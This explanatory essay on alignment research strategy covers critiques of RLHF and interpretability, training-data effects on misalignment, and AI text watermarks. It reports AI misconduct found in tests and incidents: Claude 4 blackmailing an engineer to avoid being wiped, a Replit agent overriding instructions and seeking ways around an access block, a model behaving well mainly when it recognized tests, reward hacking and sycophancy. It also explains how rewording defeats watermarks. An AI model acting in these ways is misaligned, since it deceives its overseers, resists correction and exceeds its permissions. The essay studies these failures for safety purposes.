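Soares was kinder to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. He thinks it would solve the hard part only if the tools kept working after a sharp left turn, the AI's design allowed people to point it at a goal of their choice, and the tools revealed enough for them to do it. He doubts all three, but he still wants more people to work on interpretability because better tools would make some other plan easier to carry out.

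He comes closer to dismissing ELK, although he praises everyone he criticizes and says that people who make bad attempts are no more to blame than those who never try. He worries about how the field divides its effort, and compares it to a pandemic-preparedness field that ignores the worst diseases and concentrates on getting people to eat well. He would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred different attempts at the hard part, even if he doubted each one. He saw only a handful, and predicted "death by problem not assailed".

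Soares also worries about false assurance. He says some researchers study how to get a language model to answer moral questions, call this alignment, and convince themselves that alignment is easy. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the review, makes the same complaint about calling image-recognition software "aligned" when it merely asks for help with ambiguous pictures. Neither shows that anyone became less cautious as a result.

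### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth tries to explain why researchers choose the wrong problems. He starts with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice works on ELK for a few months, correctly realizes she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob picks an easier problem and soon has some small results. He feels he is making progress, and funders can see it too, so they keep paying him. If this happens with every newcomer, most of the field ends up on easy problems. A third researcher, Carol, notices a hard problem, sees no way to begin, and switches to something easier within seconds. She finds a justification later. If someone argues her out of it, Wentworth says, she will find another.

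AI companies may select ideas in a similar way. Wentworth describes a chief executive who hears from two safety experts. One says that alignment is very hard and that racing to build AGI is incompatible with it. The other's views leave some room for racing. The executive adopts the more convenient view, and the company then simplifies it into an even more convenient version.

These stories are plausible, but they can't show that the field has made a mistake, because Wentworth's model predicts that researchers will crowd around easy problems whether or not those are the right ones to work on. He allows that they could be, but takes the mistake for granted. He doesn't expect to convert the people he criticizes, and tells them they are not his audience. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of someone with a physics PhD, and keep them mostly apart from the existing field.

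Alice is the more worrying character for those who hope criticism will move researchers to harder problems. She took the hard problem seriously and left technical alignment research because of it, without any prompting from a critic. A real person described something similar in a comment on an essay about modest alignment methods. The commenter found it unbearable to think about what goals to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but could think about how to make a language model honest and perhaps help with that.

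### How likely a sudden jump is

Several of the researchers Soares reviewed replied that he was too sure of the sharp left turn. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view about a 20% probability. Rohin Shah thought the turn was unlikely and said he was trying to solve alignment in the circumstances he did expect. Paul Christiano, whose organization developed ELK, wanted to see concretely how a sharp left turn would defeat particular methods before treating it as the main obstacle. Wentworth answered that making the problem concrete might be the hard part.

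The value of switching from an existing method to the hard part depends heavily on whether AI improves gradually or jumps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's work on an existing method removes 10 units of risk if AI improves gradually and none if it jumps, while a year's work on the hard part removes 1 unit either way. If a jump has a 20% chance, work on the existing method removes 8 units on average, so a researcher who switches does 7 units less good. If a jump has a 95% chance, work on the existing method removes half a unit on average, so switching gains half a unit. But a researcher who gives up safety work then loses half a unit, so the criticism reduces risk overall only if it leads more researchers to switch than to give up.

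Holden Karnofsky argued in 2023 that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety research hardly grew and produced no great surprises. He thought developers might get roughly human-level AI systems to do what they intend using measures people could already describe, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, or attacking their own systems to find faults. They could then run many copies of the well-behaved systems, which would outnumber misaligned ones and do far more safety research than people can. He compared this approach to a bednet full of holes, which may still prevent malaria.

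Karnofsky admitted that this would take luck. AI might become much more capable than its supervisors before they have a safe human-level system to help them, and even if they get one, they might have only months to use it. He thought each of the main objections was plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. He also suspected that some people believe only a brilliant insight can help because they enjoy looking for insights and dislike dealing with regulators and the press. This explanation has the same weakness as Wentworth's explanation of Carol's choices, because either could be true of someone whose conclusion is correct.

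### Simple and insufficient methods

Chris Leong pointed out in 2023 that several advances in alignment had come from surprisingly simple methods. Researchers can steer a model towards an idea by recording its internal activity while it processes that idea and adding the recording to its activity later. One lie detector works by putting follow-up questions to the model and running a basic statistical test on the answers, and it also worked on models it wasn't designed for. Another searches inside the model for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. Leong also included RLHF. People had long worried that AIs would take instructions too literally, and OpenAI seemed to have largely fixed this in language models with RLHF almost at the first attempt.

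One reader objected that the examples would not persuade people who doubted that such methods would work on much more capable models, or on an AI that hid its aims. Another thought that language models had been a lucky case, and that training them to plan would produce agents that seek power. New experiments cast doubt on the second lie detector, though other people then disputed those experiments. Leong had conceded in advance that all of these methods were probably far from sufficient, and that some might be a trap if people came to rely on them and they then stopped working on more capable models.

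Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, agrees more with the critics but reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks no known method, or combination of methods, would reliably align a superintelligence, but he still wants people to work on insufficient ones. These methods may be good enough for slightly superhuman systems, which could then help with the rest of the problem, and they may become parts of a better plan. Researchers also learn how to get a method working in practice, and organizations learn how to run large projects. But he warns that people who work on such methods tend to slip from calling a method useful to saying it might be enough.

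### What critics held against RLHF

RLHF is the best test of this argument, because critics attacked it by name and companies had to decide whether to use it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps, which developers often repeat:

1. The developers have a pretrained model write several answers and ask people which they prefer.
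2. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences and express them as a score.
3. They train the first model to write answers that get high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

In the last step, training therefore tries to maximize

average score from the reward model − penalty for drifting

Without the penalty, models often learn to write nonsense that scores well. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells the story of an OpenAI model trained with a reward for positive sentiment. The model apparently learned that weddings were the most positive subject, and it answered every prompt by describing a wedding party.

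More fundamentally, people reward what looks good to them. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only a flat picture, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. An AI that is better than its judges at a task could mislead them in subtler ways. Yudkowsky had also argued that people's errors follow patterns, and that a model that learns perfectly from their judgements learns the errors as well.

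Some critics thought RLHF made no progress on choosing the right goal for an AI. One contributor to *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment* called it "just a far cry from what we need, by itself". Others thought it did harm, either by hiding misalignment behind polite behavior or by making AI more useful and so speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, answered these charges in 2023. He said he had expected the method to run into serious difficulties, and had worked on it partly to make research on those difficulties possible, because most researchers would not be interested in how RLHF might fail until someone had made it work. More ambitious proposals, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to train models on human judgements.

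He did not believe that RLHF kept developers from looking for deeper solutions. Researchers could still train and study models without it. He thought developers who lacked RLHF would cover up the same problems with cruder tricks, because a superficial problem seldom forces anyone to find a deep solution. Chan, by contrast, had thought website owners would move to HTTPS if browsers gave them nothing easier.

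Christiano and his critics disagreed most about how much his work had sped up AI progress. His guess was a few tenths of a percent over about three years, or a matter of days. Oliver Habryka replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and held a conversation, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well as RLHF. OpenAI changed several things at once, so no one can tell from ChatGPT's success how much RLHF contributed.

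Christiano granted that if training on human judgements were bound to fail, most of the benefits he claimed would disappear. But he thought the existing arguments showed only that an AI might well learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions. He said they could support a probability of 50%, but not 90%.

### RLHF's record

By July 2023, when Casper and colleagues published their survey, RLHF had become the main way to prepare a language model for release, and developers had used it on GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat. Criticism did not visibly slow its adoption. RLHF made models give answers that people liked, so companies had a commercial reason to use it whatever they thought about the distant future. Commercial interest thus favored this partial measure, whereas at Twitter it had worked against text-message codes. Christiano also thought imitating good examples worked nearly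 as well, so a company that gave up RLHF could have continued with something similar.

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF. They think better engineering could deal with 13 of them, but describe the other 10 as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a different method. Some problems already appear on tasks of ordinary difficulty. In one study they cite, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In others, people judging the same answers agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time.

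Training on comparisons between pairs of answers can also favour the wrong one. Casper and colleagues imagine a judge who always values one kind of answer at 1. The judge values another kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but at 0 in the rest because the judge overlooks its value. Even by these judgements, the second kind is worth 4 on average, but it loses 60% of the comparisons, so training favours the first.

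Their survey criticises RLHF but still calls it useful, and recommends combining it with other safeguards for defence-in-depth. They add that safeguards which fail independently of RLHF may be hard to find, because many of its problems affect machine learning in general.

Several of the warnings came true. Casper and colleagues report that models trained with RLHF still made things up, revealed private information and let users get around their restrictions. They also describe sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. RLHF had not eliminated it and sometimes made it worse, although it was unclear how much of it RLHF caused. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much.

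Users could see the flattery and OpenAI could undo the update, but Yudkowsky's argument is about failures that nobody survives to correct. RLHF's record on weaker systems is therefore not enough to tell whether he is right. Still, many developers adopted RLHF, a partial measure, while critics were explaining, mostly correctly, what was wrong with it.

### Where the researchers went

Companies adopted RLHF for their own reasons, but researchers choose their projects partly by listening to each other, so the critique was more likely to influence them. Interpretability is the easiest field to follow. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Some critics had opposed it throughout. In a comment on Nanda's work, one of them said he had deliberately left interpretability out of a list of important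 safety problems in 2021, and complained that it had dominated for years anyway. Soares, however, had encouraged people to work on interpretability, so its growth doesn't mean that researchers ignored everyone who worried about the hard part.

Nanda's team later stopped aiming to work out completely how a neural network functions, as it explains in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now picks problems that bear on the safety of future AI and tests its methods on practical tasks. It says it lost confidence in the old goal mainly because progress, both its own and other people's, had been disappointing.

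The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate pieces that people can interpret. Leong had cited this technique as an example of a simple method that works. The researchers kept improving its technical scores without learning whether it was useful. They then tried it on practical tasks, expecting classifiers built with it to handle unfamiliar data better, but the classifiers generally did not. The technique remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

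The team's favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find the internal pattern that accompanied this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method, which supports Leong's general point but not his choice of example.

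The episode partly supports Yudkowsky's warning that an AI might come to look better in tests than it is. But he also feared that many such problems would appear only in systems too dangerous to study. This problem appeared in a model researchers could examine, and they found a partial remedy without understanding most of how the model worked internally.

Ngo objected to the team's change of direction in the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had accepted only plans that produced results within ten years. He thought that much of AI safety no longer tried to solve misalignment, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Shah replied that many people believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially, as they do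 in most areas of life. Another reply, apparently Nanda's, agreed with Shah. Its writer did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, and thought that searching for a great breakthrough might reduce the risk even more or might waste a lot of time.

When Shah pressed him, Ngo said he had mainly meant people who gather evidence to persuade politicians, and that he considered Nanda's work more principled than that. He also said that he and Shah had both exaggerated. Shah had taken him for someone who thinks everybody will die without a deep theory of intelligence, and Ngo had treated people who work on gradual improvements as if they had given up. Each heard a more extreme message than the other meant to send, even though both are specialists who know each other's work.

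Other critics attack the compromise itself. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers now have to compete with simpler methods that never look inside a model, so their work survives if it scores well, even if it explains little. It tells researchers to choose between understanding models and improving scores. DeepMind's team had not demanded that choice, since it called ambitious interpretability work one bet among several and did not ask anyone to stop.

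Critics themselves report that they failed to redirect the field. In 2022 Soares estimated that three to six people were doing one kind of fundamental research and wished there were fifty. In 2024 Wentworth wrote that work on easy problems had mostly won out, though he had met theorists at a conference who were making progress on hard ones. Ngo made his complaint in 2025. These are the impressions of people who were already unhappy with the field, and they don't show what researchers would have done without the criticism. The growth of interpretability doesn't show this either, because alignment research as a whole was rapidly gaining people and money, and the newcomers may not have left other alignment work. A better test would count the people and grants in each kind of research every year and ask researchers who changed direction why.

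The evidence about funders is even weaker. Wentworth says they reward visible results, which would steer money towards easier problems regardless of what critics wrote, but he gives no figures.

Some of those who insisted on the hard part seem the most discouraged. Ngo says that many of the older generation have also given up, and that Yudkowsky and others no longer think the fundamental progress they once hoped for is plausible. Ngo still thinks it is, and he wants younger researchers to know that it is at least possible in principle, so that they don't give up on it before understanding what it was.

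## Training data about misbehaving AI

Changing the material about AI in a model's training data is an alignment measure that costs little enough for a company to adopt without first settling how hard alignment is. The internet text used in pretraining includes decades of science fiction about treacherous computers and many recent essays on how AI might deceive people. If most of the powerful AIs in that text lie, scheme and resist being switched off, the model may predict that an AI assistant does the same, and behave that way when developers train it to be an assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

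Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a simple demonstration of how this could happen. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. More worryingly, while Anthropic was training Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own experiments, probably because it had been trained on the published transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra steps to stop this.

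Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, set out the hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He suggested that companies could filter out text that predicts treacherous AI, add text about well-behaved AI, or label stories as good or bad during pretraining, so that a model might learn to discount bad ones that nobody had labelled. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect first and compare remedies on small models, and he thought the leading companies should act quickly if the tests confirmed the problem. He told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

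### The reply from AI Futures Project

The hypothesis was awkward for people who write about the dangers of AI. AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a company's AI systems become misaligned, and some readers objected that such writing might cause the misalignment it warned about. The group replied later in 2025 in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

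AI Futures Project mainly argued that post-training shapes a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does. Claude 4 mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Even its faults, such as flattery, usually came from what post-training had rewarded. AI Futures Project also expected companies to spend a growing share of their computing power on training models to solve hard problems, which could make the models care about succeeding and treat everything else as an obstacle. It cited a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after being told not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent looked for ways around the block. On this view, a model could learn to break rules from being rewarded for results, regardless of what its pretraining data contained about robots.

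AI Futures Project also discussed the clearest evidence against its position, an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. Anthropic trained one copy of Claude on invented documents that described Claude as a habitual cheat, and another on documents that described it as never cheating. The first copy cheated more on a difficult task, but its cheating dropped sharply when Anthropic trained it further to address this behaviour. The group added that documents introduced late in training probably have more influence than the same documents scattered through pretraining.

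It then argued that if people ever switch on a superintelligence while hoping that odd details of its pretraining won't determine how it behaves, "we've already failed". It compared this to being locked in a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything people have ever written, and begging people not to mention Death Valley. It called for alignment methods that would reliably determine an AI's values. Nobody has such methods, so taken alone this argument could sound like a reason to dismiss modest measures such as changing the training data.

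AI Futures Project was arguing against calls for silence, however, and it did not tell anyone to avoid Turner's remedies. It said that if experiments showed a problem, companies could remove misalignment scenarios from their training data. It thought self-fulfilling misalignment would be good news, because stories about well-behaved AIs should then work too, and it asked people who believed in the effect why they weren't working on this. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the reply, had been the first to comment on Turner's post in March. He agreed with it and supported experimenting with removing "doomy" text. He asked only for a disclaimer that people should remain free to discuss misalignment, and Turner added one.

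One reader still found the reply "overly dismissive" of the hypothesis, and suspected that a model falls back on characters from its pretraining data in any situation that post-training did not cover. Anthropic later reached a similar conclusion about Claude 4, which AI Futures Project had used as its example.

### Four models that read different things about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiment on the hypothesis. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial models. Each read 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. It then read another 50 billion tokens of better or longer text in a stage called midtraining. The four main models differed only in what they read about AI:

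- One read ordinary web text.
- One read filtered text. A list of blocked terms removed nearly all discussion of AI and of sinister intelligent machines, which meant discarding 9.3% of the pretraining data.
- One read ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the total.
- One read ordinary text plus a similar amount about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations.

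The researchers then gave the models 4,174 multiple-choice questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from essays, interviews and a textbook on AI safety. The invented documents covered the situations in the essay and interview questions, with thousands for each question. The researchers wrote none for the textbook questions, so those questions could show whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

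All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Essay and interview questions | Textbook questions | Essay and interview questions after post-training |
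|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered text | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Filtering helped, but adding examples of good behavior helped much more, even though that model's training data still included all the usual text about treacherous AI. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents, an AI considers misbehaving and decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AIs in such situations, so the model had little chance to learn how an AI should act in them.

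The results for the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI fit the hypothesis less well. Its rate of misaligned choices rose by only six percentage points, and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

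Timing seems to matter a great deal, though. The model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time when the researchers added the same kind of documents only during midtraining, and 74% of the time when they added them in a short final stage. These increases extended to the textbook questions, and after post-training both models still did worse, at 42% and 43%, than the one trained on ordinary text. So text about misbehaving AI can do lasting harm, but perhaps mainly when it comes late in training. Science fiction and safety essays are normally scattered throughout pretraining, which supports AI Futures Project's point about late documents.

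Good examples also work when added late in pretraining, which makes the remedy cheap. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch cost about $35,000, but a developer with an existing model could add the documents in a final stage only 1% as long as the rest of pretraining. Adding them this way reduced misaligned choices after post-training to 9%, the same rate as including them throughout pretraining.

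Training on the documents made the models somewhat less capable. The model trained on good examples throughout averaged 45% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the one trained on ordinary text. Its scores on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning were each 11 points lower. When the researchers added the documents late in training, the average fell by only two points. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

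Tice and colleagues used a multiple-choice test because models this small can't carry out complicated tasks, but such a test is a weak guide to what a model would do if it could act. The added documents also dealt with the same dilemmas as most of the questions. When the researchers first posted *Alignment Pretraining* online in December 2025, one commenter guessed that this similarity explained much of the effect. The textbook questions partly address that objection, but they concern the same kinds of risk. Two collections of fiction about kind and loyal AIs helped much less, perhaps because stories are mostly plot and scenery.

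Adding documents about good AI is evidently not the only way to get a low score on this test. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, openly published models of about the same size as those in the experiment, reached similar scores without the added documents. They chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both are more capable than the models in the experiment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

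The December version of the study gives another reason to start early. The researchers trained their finished models further on programming and multiple-choice questions unrelated to safety. The model trained on ordinary text lost most of the alignment it had gained in post-training and returned to its earlier rate of misaligned choices, while the model trained on good examples did not get worse.

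### Why Claude blackmailed engineers in tests

Anthropic had meanwhile been trying to explain why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in one fictional test scenario. In it, an AI working through a company's emails learns that the engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or another part of post-training might have encouraged it. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act in such a story.

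They concluded that the third explanation was largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the blackmail test it worked on its own and used software tools. If post-training had been rewarding misbehaviour, more post-training should have made Claude behave worse, but its behaviour improved. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to misbehave when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may have been tied to the Claude character.

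Kutasov and colleagues then tried a version of Turner's second remedy. Before the conversational stage of training, they trained a model on invented documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

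They had first tried a more obvious approach, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation very like the ones in the tests and did not give in. Across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The fall from 65% to 19% involved different models and tests, so comparing the two results doesn't show exactly how much better the documents worked. It is still surprising that training on almost the same situations helped so little.

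The examples worked much better when the AI also explained its ethical reasons, lowering the rate to about 3%. A smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing a dilemma lowered it to about 1%. Training on near-copies of the tests took 28 times as much text to reach that level. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. These conversations were part of post-training, which supports AI Futures Project's view. Post-training could fix the problem once Anthropic knew which gap to fill.

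Training on near-copies of a test can also give false assurance. Anthropic trained only two released models this way. One was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well partly because it recognized tests, as the previous section described. After the training, it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the method makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

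They describe their methods as only part of a solution. They don't think the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they say that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved.

### Results from other researchers

OpenAI got less encouraging results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. It tried the method on a model similar to its o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. Documents about misbehaving AI made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning, a kind of post-training that AI Futures Project had expected to matter more and more. Documents about well-behaved AI did not improve the model's results in more realistic tests of conversation and independent work.

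OpenAI had more success with post-training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of tests, including tests in areas the training had not covered.

What a model has read may still influence what it learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues had models read documents about a specification, a company's written account of how its model should behave, and then gave them identical further training. Models that had read about different specifications could learn different values from the same examples.

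*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that this influence was easy to undo. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, mixed with ordinary text, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still praised the charter in conversation just as before.

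Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's rules out of the later examples to test whether reading about them was enough. Reading about the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in their largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. They consider this effect weak, and it is far from reliable, but 34 points is a substantial gain for rules that the later training never demonstrated. They also acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones the study copied.

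In one experiment, the documents made misalignment worse. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that a model which learns to cheat on programming tasks may start misbehaving in other ways, perhaps because it associates cheating with being bad. The researchers had a model read about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model accepted this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. The researchers did prevent the wider misbehaviour with a much simpler method, which was to tell the model while it was learning to cheat that cheating was acceptable in this case.

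Jose and Stastny think such documents can teach a model a new association but have trouble replacing an existing one. If so, they may work well for an invented charter and badly for ideas about AI that the model has already seen thousands of times. In both of these experiments, a developer who relied on talking to the model would have concluded that the documents had worked. This false assurance is a stronger argument for caution than the one about superintelligence, because it arises in models that researchers can already test.

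### Whether the reply delayed anyone

Turner made his proposal in March 2025, and AI Futures Project replied later that year. In November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, its first model trained with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, and it has used those methods in every model since. The first version of *Alignment Pretraining* appeared in December, and the finished paper went to a major machine-learning conference in 2026. A leading company therefore adopted a form of the remedy less than nine months after Turner proposed it, and before the first controlled experiment was public.

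The reply is unlikely to have delayed Anthropic much. Anthropic may not have needed Turner's proposal, since it had its own research on how invented documents change a model, including the reward-hacking experiment that AI Futures Project discussed. It also had an immediate reason to act, because its own models were blackmailing people in tests. It adopted the measure alongside other safety training, so there is no sign that adding good examples displaced anything stronger.

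Filtering, by contrast, lost support because the people who tested it found something better. In its first version, *Alignment Pretraining* said the team did not expect to recommend removing discussion of AI. The team feared that a model that had never read about misalignment would be less useful for alignment research and would give policymakers worse advice about the risks. Filtering may still be worthwhile for narrower material. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organization, suggested in *Transformer* that if descriptions of security measures were removed, an AI would have to work out how to get around them itself and would make mistakes that people could catch.

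Critics of filtering can therefore recommend an alternative that costs about the same. On the essay and interview questions before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points and good examples lowered it by 36. Switching from filtering to good examples therefore lowers the rate by another 22 points, while dropping filtering without replacing it raises the rate by 14. Under the break-even rule, two upgrades more than make up for three dropouts, whereas critics of text-message codes needed dozens of upgrades for each dropout. This assumes that answers to a multiple-choice test are evidence of real harm, which remains uncertain.

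It is harder to tell whether the reply discouraged other companies. OpenAI tested the idea within a few months of the first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, so it evidently did not dismiss the idea in advance. If it decided against using such documents, its own disappointing results would be enough to explain the decision. Baines and colleagues complain that there is little public evidence about how well the method works, although it has become a prominent approach to alignment. Companies would have to disclose more about what they train their models on, and why, before anyone could tell whether a critic had persuaded one of them not to use the method.

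## Watermarks in AI-written text

Outsiders can rarely tell why an AI company declined to use a safety measure. OpenAI's text watermark is an exception, because the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents about it in 2024. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Anyone with the key can use it to check whether the model wrote a passage, which might help a teacher spot an essay written by ChatGPT. The watermark is a partial measure because it works poorly on short passages and people can weaken it by rewriting the text.

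### How a watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time by calculating how likely each possible next token is and picking one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A watermark biases the pick. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a well-known scheme in which a secret key randomly sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the watermark makes the model slightly more likely to pick green tokens. In the original version, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the lists change with the preceding token, so no single word becomes suspiciously common. A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

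Suppose that half the vocabulary is green at every step. About half the tokens in human writing will then be green, and suppose the watermark raises that to 60%. For a passage of n tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, which grows in proportion to the length of a watermarked passage, while the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, which grows only with the square root of the length. A watermarked passage four times as long has a z about twice as high. *Yet Another Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) equates a z of 2.33 with about 99% confidence. Flagging every passage above that threshold wrongly flags about one human passage in a hundred.

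| Length in tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens expected with the watermark | Green tokens needed to flag the passage | Watermarked passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 62 | 38% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 117 | 69% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 224 | 95% |

The 60% figure is invented, but OpenAI's results for textGrain, the watermark it now uses, follow the same pattern. In OpenAI's tests on writing about psychology, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). It did much worse on mathematics, where often only one next token is correct, which leaves no choice for the watermark to influence.

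Rewording weakens the pattern because the new words are green only at the rate expected by chance. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed, according to the title of Rijo's article. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) proved in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that heavy editing can make textGrain undetectable in cases where some older watermarks would survive. OpenAI designed textGrain to preserve more of the model's normal randomness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a toy watermark that preserves just as much randomness and is still detectable in a case where textGrain is not, so the weakness comes from textGrain's particular design.

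*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two main assumptions, no watermark can withstand every determined remover. The remover must be able to tell whether a changed text is still good, and to make changes that often keep it good and could eventually turn it into almost any other good answer to the same question. Zhang and colleagues expect such assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve. They also removed three existing watermarks from language models' output with little loss of quality. Their proof doesn't show that watermarks fail to catch people who make no serious effort to remove them.

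### The tool OpenAI held back

OpenAI had had working prototypes for a couple of years by August 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that the tool was 99.9% effective when it had enough of ChatGPT's text to examine, and that OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI then updated an old blog post to confirm that the watermark existed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024). The update, in OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), gave several reasons for caution:

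- The watermark survived light paraphrasing but not thorough rewriting, so bad actors could easily get around it.
- It might stigmatize people who use AI as a writing aid, such as non-native speakers of English.
- Even a low rate of false alarms would add up to many of them across a large volume of text.
- OpenAI had put images and audio first, because people widely considered them riskier.

The Journal's documents contained another reason, which OpenAI did not mention in its statement. Nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed in April 2023 said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text and a rival did not. Willison also quotes a separate survey from that month, in which people worldwide supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one.

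### False alarms

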